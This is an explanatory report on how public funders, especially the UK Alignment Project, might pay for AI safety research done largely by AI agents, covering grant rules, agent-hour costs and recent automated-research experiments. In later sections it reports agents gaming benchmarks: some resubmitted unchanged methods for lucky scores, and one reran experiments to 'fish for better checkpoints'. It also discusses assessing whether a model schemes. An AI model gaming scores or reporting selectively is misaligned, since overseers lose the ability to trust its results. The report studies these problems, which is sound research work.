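# Public funding for AI safety research when AI systems do much of the work

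## How public research grants work and what AI agents change

A public research grant is money that a government body gives to a university or similar institution so that a named researcher can carry out a project of their own design. Most of the money pays people for their work. In AI safety research, which studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, software can now do part of that work for a few dollars an hour. Public funders built their rules around salaries and now have to work out what to buy, and on what terms, when software does much of the work.

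### The anatomy of a grant

Every grant has a principal investigator, a person who writes the proposal, leads the work and answers to the funder for it. The European Research Council, the European Union's funder of basic science, backs teams under a single principal investigator. The other researchers have less authority over how to carry out the project, according to *ERC Grants*, a guide from the UK Research Office. In US health research, applicants also list all key personnel, justify each person's role and state their effort in "person months", according to *Create a Budget*, advice from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. That institute is part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research.

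The proposal then goes to reviewers. At the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a programme officer with a scientific background reads it, usually together with outside experts in the field, and the agency aims to answer within six months. Monmouth University, citing the agency's accounts, reports 8,377 new awards against 43,532 proposals in fiscal 2025, a success rate of 19%. To move faster, the agency has recently shifted away from the usual three or more reviews and given programme officers more discretion, according to the University of Utah's *Changes to NSF Peer Review Process*.

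Applicants fix the budget before the work begins, commonly for two to five years. Five years is the maximum for an R01, the NIH's standard project grant. NIH reviewers judge scientific merit separately from the budget, but a request that is far too high or too low counts against the proposal because it suggests that the applicant doesn't understand the work. During the grant, the researcher sends the funder progress reports, usually every year, and a final report at the end. NSF grantees must also share the data behind their publications.

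Funders divide a budget into direct costs, which belong to one project, and indirect costs (overhead), which are a share of the institution's general expenses, such as buildings and administration. The AAU, an association of leading North American research universities, says direct costs make up 67 to 75 percent of a typical US federal grant. Most of that pays for staff. NIAID tells applicants to expect personnel to make up about 80 percent of their proposed budget, and equipment and supplies the rest.

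That figure is a rule of thumb for applicants. The figure in university accounts is lower, partly because they include overhead. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population* covers research spending at American universities from all sources, public and private. In fiscal 2024, salaries and benefits were $51.5 billion out of $117.6 billion, which is 44% of the total and 56% of direct costs. Another $10.5 billion of the direct costs went to partner institutions, which also pay staff, so the true staff share must be somewhat higher. Salaries and benefits have hardly changed as a share of the total since 2010, when they were 42%. Software, which is listed separately, accounted for about 0.2%.

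### Alignment research, with and without a score

Alignment research is the part of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems reliably act as people intend. Typical problems include stopping a model from lying under pressure or from agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe. *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a UK government press release from July 2025, says that today's methods of control will probably not be enough for more capable systems.

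Some of this work comes with a score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an experiment on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small, weak AI model teaches a more capable one. The weak model stands in for humans who may one day have to supervise systems cleverer than themselves, and the aim is to find a training method that lets the strong model do better than its teacher. The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

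PGR = (strong model's score after weak teaching − weak teacher's score) ÷ (strong model's best possible score − weak teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the strong model could get 80% at best. A method that brings the strong model to 75% has a PGR of 0.75. A computer can calculate this after every attempt, and researchers can guard against flukes and cheating with a held-out test that neither they nor any AI system working on the problem can see or optimise for. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, chose the problem because it suits automation so well. In a technical write-up, Anthropic calls the problem "outcome-gradable", unlike most of today's alignment research.

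An overall safety assessment has no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for an estimate of the probability that a new AI system is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). Researchers cannot responsibly test this directly, because they would have to put the system where it could do serious harm and watch what happened. They instead use substitutes, such as honesty tests and probes of the model's internal workings. They then have to judge how much each substitute reveals about whether the system is scheming, and how far the substitutes share the same weaknesses.

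The second judgement can matter far more than the first. If three tests each have a one in ten chance of passing a scheming model and they fail independently, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. If they share a single blind spot, the figure may be one in ten, and the assessor has no benchmark to show which is right. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute class this as a hard-to-supervise task, meaning one that has no clear measure of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Experts can be wrong together for a long time, as 19th-century physicists were about the aether, the medium through which they supposed light to travel. Later experiments exposed that mistake, but an over-optimistic safety assessment might be exposed only after the dangerous system was in use.

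### Three things to buy

Alignment projects used to need researchers' time and some computing time to test their ideas. They can now also pay for AI research agents, which propose ideas, run experiments and report results over many steps with little human help. Anthropic calls an agent working on an alignment problem an automated alignment researcher.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used all three inputs in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. People chose ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy, and the benchmarks for measuring each. Five agents then worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper and used it to train a small model. It then saw the score on a shared leaderboard and started again. Each attempt used up to about half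 an hour of experiment compute on an H200, a high-end processor for AI work. Experiment compute is processor time for training and testing the models under study, and doesn't include the computing that runs the agents.

The usual way to pay for agents is with API credits, which are prepaid use of a company's AI model over the internet, charged by the amount of text processed. The natural unit of cost is the agent-hour, one hour of work by one AI research agent. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent-hour at roughly $4, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers, but the $4 excludes the compute used for experiments. Anthropic's earlier figure of $22 includes the cost of training models, so the two agent-hour figures aren't directly comparable.

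AI agents can replace some human time, especially in the slow cycle of coding a method, running it and trying the next. But each additional agent needs computing time for its experiments and produces results that somebody has to assess. Anthropic suggests that evaluation could become the main bottleneck in alignment research. A grant that funded many more agent-hours without increasing the budgets for computing and evaluation would probably be held up by a shortage of one or the other.

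### Why agent time fits old categories badly

The Alignment Project's *Cost Guidance* sets the budget rules for a British-led public fund for AI safety research. Its headings are personnel, materials and minor equipment, licensing and access, travel, and overhead. Personnel covers the payroll costs of staff "whose time can be supported by a full audit trail". An AI agent can log every step it takes, which is a fuller audit trail than a postdoc typically keeps, but it has no payroll costs. On a plain reading, the cost of using it belongs under licensing and access, with software, datasets and cloud computing.

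Researchers buy agent time the way they buy any metered supply, from a company's price list and without an employment contract, but the work agents do seems much closer to that of staff. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the agents' duties could be those of a junior researcher. They were to survey the literature, propose a method, write the code, document it and learn from colleagues' results. Agents also need direction and supervision, which reagents do not, and a person has to answer for what they produce.

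AI agents differ from staff most in how quickly a project can start and stop using them. A university may need months to hire a postdoc and cannot easily end the contract halfway. Anthropic ran nine agents for a combined 800 hours over five days and then stopped. At forty hours a week, 800 hours is between four and five person-months, but person-months are a poor unit for agent work, because an hour of it does not produce the same amount of research as an hour of human work. If a grant form requires a level of effort for each year, applicants have no good way to record such a short burst of work, or to leave room for one they did not foresee.

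AI agents also change quickly. Anthropic's April 2026 experiment used Claude Opus 4.6, and by August Chen and colleagues were using Claude Opus 4.8. An applicant who waits six months for a decision and then works for three years can hardly say in the proposal which agents the project will use, what they will be able to do or how much they will cost.

### Why public funders might act at all

AI companies make the agents and already do a good deal of alignment research. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* points to work that outsiders often struggle to do because it depends on access to the most advanced models and large amounts of compute. Grants cannot easily match those advantages, so the case for public money has to rest on work that the companies neglect or cannot credibly do for themselves.

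OpenAI argues part of that case in the same announcement, which accompanied a $7.5 million contribution to the Alignment Project. It says that AI companies have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful research, and that outside groups can pursue theoretical ideas that don't fit any company's plans. Those ideas would matter a great deal if today's dominant methods stopped working as systems grew more capable. Public funders have long seen such work as their role. NSF promises support for "bold new ideas that may not attract private investment" in its *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan and FY 2025 Annual Performance Report*.

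Another argument for public funding is independence. A company earns money from releasing a model it has judged safe, while a publicly funded group has no such stake in the answer. The argument from openness is more limited, because companies also publish research. Anthropic, for example, released the code and data from its experiment with the nine agents. But a company can choose which results to release, whereas a public funder can make publication a condition of the grant.

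AI agents make it harder to secure independent research. Bowkis and colleagues warn that agents that share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), data and training processes will produce research with correlated errors. If most public projects rent their agents from the same two or three companies, groups that appear independent may repeat one another's mistakes and those of the companies. A public funder might therefore have reason to pay for some work by people alone, or for agents built on several models, even where a single supplier would be cheaper.

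The British government is still putting money into AI safety. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute, to cover testing, research and technical standards.

### What a funder has to decide

Hardly anyone has written about how public bodies should fund automated safety research specifically. The closest evidence comes from philanthropic grants and from other sciences that had to fund expensive machines. That evidence is relevant to a few choices. The most basic is how much human time, agent time and experiment compute to pay for, and whether the money for agents should come out of the money for people.

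A funder can also give computing time or credits instead of money, which is called an in-kind allocation. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will have both kinds of support. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists £100 million of government funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, largely in compute, model credits and access to models. Credits may cost the company less than their face value, which makes them easy to give. They also tie researchers to the company's models, whereas cash would let them switch to a better or cheaper one.

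The timing of spending matters more for AI agents than for salaries, because the amount of agent time a pound buys can change during a grant. A funder could spend early, hold money back, or make a staged grant, in which later and larger payments depend on results or needs shown earlier. Funders could also choose different kinds of recipients. Grants usually go to a professor with a team of students and postdocs, but a project that runs mostly on agents might need two experienced people and a large account of AI credits, at a university or elsewhere.

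Somebody then has to check the results. In conventional peer review, experts spend most of their effort on the proposal, before any work has begun, and agents can produce finished work faster than experts can read it. Bowkis and colleagues expect that in the later stages of automation, human researchers will act much like a funding body evaluating what a grant has produced. They also count steering a body of research and dividing resources between its directions among the hard-to-supervise tasks, so a funder cannot assume that its own judgement of what to back next is sound.

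## The UK's Alignment Project, a public fund for safety researchers

The Alignment Project is a grant fund for alignment research, led by the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Institute wrote the fund's rules in the summer of 2025. According to Resolution, an alignment non-profit, automated experiments became feasible when coding agents improved rapidly in late 2025. The Institute therefore wrote the rules for teams of people with computers, and probably not for one or two people directing dozens of agents. Some of the rules suit a project of the latter kind well, but others would hinder it.

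### From launch to sixty grants

The government launched the fund on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. The coalition behind it included public bodies such as the Canadian AI Safety Institute and UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences also joined. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million. According to the UK government, AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and private investors offered venture capital to companies working on alignment.

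The Alignment Project's main aim was to bring in new people. Geoffrey Irving, the Institute's chief scientist at the time, later said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the world had not treated alignment as a problem worth giving to the best researchers from other fields. The Institute invited applications from mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists as well as computer scientists, including people who had never considered working on alignment.

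The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The Institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Fewer than 8% of applications succeeded, compared with 19% at NSF in fiscal 2025, but more than half of those shortlisted were funded. Most applications were eliminated in the first stage, for which the published timetable allowed one week.

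The fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026, when the government announced the winners. The new backers included Microsoft, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute and OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The winning projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. An even split would give each project about £450,000, though the total may include credits as well as cash.

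The Institute highlighted three projects to show the range of the fund's work. In one of them, LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning. Bengio also sits on the fund's advisory board. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, and the Institute told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review on.

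Economists at Yale and MIT are studying the rules and incentives around AI systems in use, including what a system should remember and forget. Two researchers at Stanford are testing an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Its behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make the results of training easier to predict. The Stanford project will need compute for experiments, while the economists' work is probably mostly theory. The Institute's descriptions of the three projects do not mention AI research agents.

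### How the fund chose projects

Applicants first submitted a short expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget. They also provided a career profile and the team's five most relevant research outputs. Reviewers then applied five criteria, all of which an application had to meet, set out in the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. The proposal had to be relevant, feasible, innovative and "actionable", meaning that somebody could use the results, and the team had to be likely to deliver, judging by its expertise and track record.

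Shortlisted applicants worked for about four weeks with a research sponsor, an expert from the UK AI Security Institute who helped them refine the scope, methods and budget. A panel then judged the full application. The sponsor did not sit on that panel, to avoid "advocacy bias", according to the Institute's published answers to applicants, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

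The criterion about the team is the hardest to apply to a project done mainly by agents. The Institute welcomed newcomers but warned that applicants were less likely to be approved if they couldn't show they had delivered work in the field. Past papers show that an applicant can devise a method, run experiments and write up the results, but agents now do much of that. The papers are weaker evidence that the applicant can direct fifty agents or notice when one of them cheats on a benchmark.

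An applicant's track record still has some value, because people chose the problems and benchmarks for Chen and colleagues' agents, and experienced researchers are probably better at such choices. It may even matter more than it used to, because a language model can write a plausible 1,200-word proposal in a minute, and a funder with a week to sort through 800 proposals needs evidence that is harder to fake.

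A trial run would be better evidence. An applicant could run an experiment the size of Anthropic's five-day run during the four weeks with a sponsor and hand over the complete logs. Its 800 agent-hours would cost about $18,000, at $22 an hour including model training. Few small groups would risk that much on an application, but the fund could pay. Trials for all 101 shortlisted applicants would have cost about $1.8 million, or 5% of the £27 million.

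Other eligibility rules cause less trouble. The lead applicant must have an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole grant, so a person answers for what the agents produce. The Institute does not favour large teams. One or two people can apply, and the Institute may match independent researchers with an organisation that can administer the money.

After the award, grantees typically speak to their sponsor once a month. That is sensible for a postdoc, but an agent that runs around the clock can spend 720 hours on a mistaken idea between calls. For agent-heavy projects, it would probably make more sense to talk before each large run than on a fixed schedule.

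### What grantees could buy

The fund covers all eligible costs, normally between £50,000 and £1 million per project. The cash can pay for salaries, operations and research expenses, and compute credits come separately. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* doesn't mention API credits. They almost certainly count as licensing and access, as cloud computing does, if the applicant can show they are essential and in proportion to the project's length, but a cautious finance office would still want written confirmation.

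Overhead is a bigger problem. An applicant can claim none, claim 20% of labour costs without extra paperwork, or calculate the real figure and submit it for review. Suppose two projects each have £400,000 of direct costs. If the first spends £360,000 on salaries, the 20% option gives its university £72,000 for overhead. If the second spends £80,000 on salaries and the rest on agents and computing, its university gets £16,000. The second project needs fewer desks, but it probably needs as much accounting and legal work, and more help with data storage and security. Its university would do better to calculate the real overhead, even though the review would be slower.

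The Institute also rules out contingency costs. A team can forecast a year's salaries quite accurately, but the cost of agents depends on how many attempts a problem takes and on prices that may change before the work begins. Applicants who overestimate this cost look wasteful, while those who underestimate it may run out of computing halfway through. Grantees can ask for more money later, but the Institute doesn't guarantee it. A reserve that grantees could spend only with the sponsor's agreement would solve most of this problem at little risk to the funder.

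The fund's timetable suits projects that use AI agents better than projects that need to hire staff. The Institute recommended 4 to 6 months for projects it funded directly, and 6 to 24 months for the fund in general. It wanted work to begin about two weeks after the parties signed the funding agreement. Several applicants pointed out that they could not recruit a researcher that quickly, and the Institute replied that they could include hiring time in their plans. A researcher with a clear problem and a good way of checking results could set agents to work on the first day.

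### Who carries the computing bill

The fund pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee reports on the agreed milestones. In exceptional circumstances it may make one payment in advance. The Institute's earlier Challenge Fund at first paid only when a project was complete. The Institute switched it to monthly payments in 2025 to ease cash flow, particularly for smaller organisations, according to *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*.

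Paying in arrears works well enough for salaries, because a university pays its staff roughly the same amount every month and can wait a few weeks for the money. But agents can run up most of a project's costs in a single burst. Twenty agents working around the clock for 30 days put in 14,400 agent-hours. At $22 each, the bill is about $317,000, and the grantee would have to cover all of it before the first payment arrived. API credits make the wait longer, because researchers pay for them before the work starts.

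A large university could absorb such a bill, but a non-profit with two researchers probably couldn't. It might run fewer agents, or run them more slowly, to conserve cash. The fund would then unintentionally favour rich institutions. The existing exception for advance payment could prevent this, but applicants can't plan around it because the Institute decides case by case.

Paying in arrears protects the taxpayer, since the Institute sees a report before it pays. The Institute could keep much of that protection by buying the computing itself and releasing it in instalments, each dependent on the last report. The grantee would not have to pay for the computing up front, and the Institute could stop a failing project before most of the money was spent.

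The milestones would also need care, because agents can easily meet a target for the number of experiments or papers. Grantees can deliver papers, code, experiments or prototypes, and at the end the Institute's team checks whether they have met all the agreed outcomes. Where a problem has a score, a milestone could instead require a particular result on a held-out test. For tasks that are hard to supervise, someone has to read the work.

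### Credits from AI companies

Donated credits also save the grantee money at no cost to the taxpayer. Both AWS and Anthropic donated computing to the fund. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* names Anthropic as a second source, and LatestLY's *Anthropic Joins UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project To Contribute Compute Resources* (2025) reproduces a post in which Anthropic described its part as "contributing compute resources". The fund's website, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, now lists API credits alongside cloud computing.

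Cloud credits buy processor time, which researchers can use to study any model whose weights are public. API credits make a project dependent on particular AI developers, and this dependence grows the more the project relies on agents.

Those developers are also the firms that alignment researchers study. A group might want to show that a company's safety training fails while using agents that the same company supplies for free. Even without any threat from the company, researchers who hope for more credits next year may drift towards questions it would welcome. The company also sets the terms of use for its models, and it can let a donation lapse with much less fuss than a government cutting a budget. The fund is too new for anyone to know whether any of this happens.

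The correlated errors that Bowkis and colleagues warn about are also a technical risk here. If the same company made the agent and the model under study, the agent may share the blind spot that the researcher is looking for.

In the Alignment Project, a public body, the Institute, stands between donor and researcher and runs the selection. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) describes a more direct arrangement, in which the company, an AI developer, suggests research directions and takes the proposals itself. It offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its model-training service, for safety research on models with public weights. OpenAI says that its contribution to the Alignment Project does not influence the selection and only increases the number of already vetted projects that the fund can support. That is easy to believe of the first round, because OpenAI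 announced the money months after applications had closed. But the rules allow each funder in the coalition to score applications by its own criteria, and in a later round a company could do so from the start.

The rules on publication are a weaker safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute said it would decide any restrictions case by case, depending on the type of project and the source of funding, and advised applicants to clarify the requirements with their funder before sharing results. Much of the case for public funding rests on independence and openness. Guaranteeing researchers the right to publish, including unwelcome findings about a donor's models, would have little downside for the fund, though it might lose a donor or two.

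Cash would not tie researchers to a donor, but it may not buy them access to the best agents. Resolution's founders expect some of the most advanced models to stay out of general release for significant periods, and they think developers may refuse to share them with outside groups that have not invested heavily in security. The founders still chose not to join an AI company, partly because "we might need to yell" if alignment proves hard.

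For now, a public funder can probably do best by combining credits with cash. It could collect credits from several developers, let grantees choose between them, and add enough cash to each award for the grantee to repeat the most important experiments with another company's agents.

### The second round

In February 2026 the Institute said that applications for the next round would open that summer. The fund's page on research topics, the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, gave the same date. By August, according to a notice on the fund's website, applications were closed and the Institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It still expected to run further academic grant programmes and referred researchers to its grants page for updates. The notice gave no reason for the change.

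Several people behind the fund have since left the Institute to found Resolution, which now has $160 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. They include Irving and Alex Holness-Tofts, who led the fund's strategy and operations, according to his profile at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Neither the notice nor Resolution's launch announcement connects these departures with the missing round.

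Gaps between funding rounds matter more when agents do the work. A group might get a promising result within weeks of starting and then have no open call through which to apply for more funding. Staff contracts keep a team together while it waits, but agents stop working when the credits run out.

The Institute has already used a format that would fit better. Its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offered grants of £50,000 to £200,000 and assessed applications as they arrived. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* lists a timetable of two to four weeks for a first answer, typically two weeks of work with a sponsor, and up to four more weeks for a decision. At that pace, a group could apply, run its agents and use the results to apply for a second grant within the same year.

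## What automated safety research has cost and achieved

In 2026 Anthropic published two experiments in which AI agents did alignment research, and reported what each cost. In both, the agents outscored human researchers on problems where a computer could grade every attempt. Agents did much worse when other groups gave them tasks closer to the work of a university team, such as inventing a new method or turning an open question into a paper.

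### Nine agents on one problem

In Anthropic's April experiment, nine agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The student had four billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the teacher had half a billion, so a training run took less than two hours. The student's main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

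The score was the performance gap recovered, which runs from 0 (the student does no better than the teacher) to 1 (it does as well as when Anthropic trained it on the correct answers). Two researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five days. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80% at best, a score of 0.23 would mean the student was right 64.6% of the time, and 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

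Anthropic gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training data. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared findings and code on a forum, while a remote server scored each submission. When Anthropic gave all the agents the same starting point, they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. A fixed workflow also hurt progress, because it kept agents from running a quick test before committing to a long one. A grant agreement that prescribed every step might have the same effect.

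The agents scored four times as high as the human researchers, probably for about the same money. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full report on the experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, puts the cost of the agents' 800 hours of work at about $18,000 for computing and model use. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, which would cost $16,800 at the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid researchers in its August study.

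That comparison somewhat favors the agents. The two researchers tuned known methods, while the agents could try anything and submit to the scoring server as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions let the agents tune their methods to the test data, so the 0.97 is probably too high. The $18,000 also excludes the cost of many development runs and the salaries of the people who built the tests, which took substantial effort.

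The researchers ran a fairer test by trying two methods from the chat task on data that the agents never saw. The new tasks were judging answers to mathematics problems and judging code. The researchers allowed themselves to adjust settings but not to change the methods. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in code, which was still double the human baseline. The second method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at code.

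Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the systems it uses to train its products, and the improvement was half a point, which is within the range of chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report it had scored 0.78 on the chat task. The method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested in this way. Wen and colleagues suspect that they set the trial up poorly, since they tried only one simple way of drawing out the model's own judgements. A single trial is weak evidence that such methods fail on large models. Still, a funder of this experiment would have had a striking result on small models and no demonstrated use for it in a product.

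### Ten failures and a broader test

In a broader August study, Chen and colleagues assigned a team of five agents to each of ten alignment failures. The agents improved the small models on all ten, though by very different amounts.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the safety gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flaw in how success is measured | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when pressured | 82% |
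| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need | 41% |
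| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had closed:

share closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

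Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and a method's total was the geometric mean of its shares on them, which multiplies the numbers and takes a root. Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4. If a method left any benchmark no better than before, its total was zero. An agent therefore couldn't score well by excelling on one benchmark and ignoring the others.

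Agents also could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a separate AI model read their code before each training run. Chen and colleagues kept one further benchmark for each failure entirely hidden. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten of these benchmarks. The methods the researchers chose for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and did well in nearly all the audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents awkward conversations and another grades the target's behaviour.

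When agents worked with only one benchmark, their results did not generalize. Funders should therefore expect to pay for several benchmarks per problem, plus at least one more that the agents never see.

The improvements also reduced the model's ability to follow detailed instructions in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A company might well refuse that trade-off in a product. The study rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but according to the appendices to Chen and colleagues' report, its check could reliably catch only falls of more than about 11 to 13 points.

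The researchers excluded 2.4% of the 1,601 runs from their reported results because the agents had cheated, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers for ideas on seven of the ten failures. The researchers averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, and each had already published on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and produced 30 in total. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and scored them in the same way as the agents' methods.

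The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, averaged across several runs, while six human proposals averaged 20%.

The researchers, however, never saw a score and had no chance to revise. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it is luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They think it supports a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

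The agents and human researchers often had similar ideas. For deception, the best human proposal and the best agent method both centered on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a plain question. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one published technique. Most of the agents' advantage seems to have come from trying a known idea dozens of times and adjusting it after each score. Human researchers could do that too, but few funders would pay them $150 an hour to do it.

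Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents do better when a person gives them a first idea. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty that didn't. They suggest that agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on such problems. But people had already picked the failures and benchmarks for both groups, and much of the expertise in this study went into those choices.

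In the last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't change the training method. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap with about 2,400 examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%.

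This is more encouraging than April's trial on Sonnet 4, though the agent had optimised against the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and the early version had already received some alignment training. Nobody has tested whether the gains would last through the further training models normally receive before release.

### Why $4 and $22 are different prices

An agent-hour cost $22 in April, including experiment compute, and $4 in August, excluding it, so the two prices are not directly comparable. A project that budgeted only $4 per agent-hour could pay for agents to propose methods but not to test them.

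Subtracting one figure from the other doesn't give the price of the computing either, because the two experiments used different versions of Claude on different problems. An agent that waits two hours for a training run may also read and write less text per hour than one that waits thirty minutes. Wen and colleagues don't say how the $22 divides between model use and computing.

In the August study, five agents worked on each failure for 48 hours, a total of 240 agent-hours, which cost $960 in model use. If they made 150 attempts at half an hour each, they used 75 hours of processor time for training. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a study of how well AI models choose experiments, prices an hour on an H100 processor at $2.50. At that price, training would have cost roughly $190 per failure, or less than a dollar per agent-hour. This estimate is approximate because the August study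 used the newer H200, and it excludes the cost of scoring the trained models.

The estimate holds only for very small models. Chen and colleagues also ran twelve agents for a week on a model with 72 billion parameters, about ten times the size of the largest in the main study. That is 2,016 agent-hours, or about $8,000 in model use at the same rate, but each training run would have needed far more compute. The price of an agent-hour so depends heavily on what the agent is studying. Applicants should list model use and experiment compute separately in a budget, and funders should be wary of any hourly price that combines them. Both prices will also soon be out of date, because AI models keep getting cheaper.

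### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

Jaffe and Sherburn tested research judgement separately from coding. An AI model chose which experiments to run on eight AI research problems, including making models resist adversarial prompts, and a fixed coding agent carried them out. Each attempt had 40 hours on one processor. They also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

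The best experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including processor time, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123, most of it salary.

These problems all came with a clear score. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the test with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, and withheld the scoring method. Its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' level to 0.54 times. Four problems are too few to rule out chance, and the second comparison is unfair because the experts could see their scores and the model could not. A drop of that size is still plausible, because without a score the models had to build their own tests, and those built by the older Claude Opus 4.5 often predicted the real result poorly.

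The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky one. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, while the strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation.

None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a new component. The better ones combined or modified published techniques. The human submissions contained no new components either, so 40 hours of processor time may be too little to invent one.

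Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training technique. The test compared their results with a human technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, apparently by reusing older methods, and Fable 5 achieved no real gain.

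This problem also had a clear score, so having one doesn't guarantee that agents will succeed. By combining and adjusting known methods, agents could make a lot of progress in Anthropic's experiments and in *TasteVal*, but very little in Epoch AI's test. At $2.50 an hour, the processor time for each model would have cost $7,500.

Both models also reran near-identical experiments and reported the luckier results. Fable 5 described its reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all the agents' research carefully, which reduces their value. Newer models that had probably been trained on the original paper came closer but still didn't match it.

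### Two papers that failed review

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions with no score. They found two research teams with unpublished papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each team's central question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of API credits and processor time for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

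One of the questions, close to alignment research, concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, and the team included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. The agent's paper on that question received 2 out of 6, a rejection. The other paper, on detecting when a model is given unfamiliar kinds of data, received 1 out of 6. David Africa, one of the reviewers, called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand".

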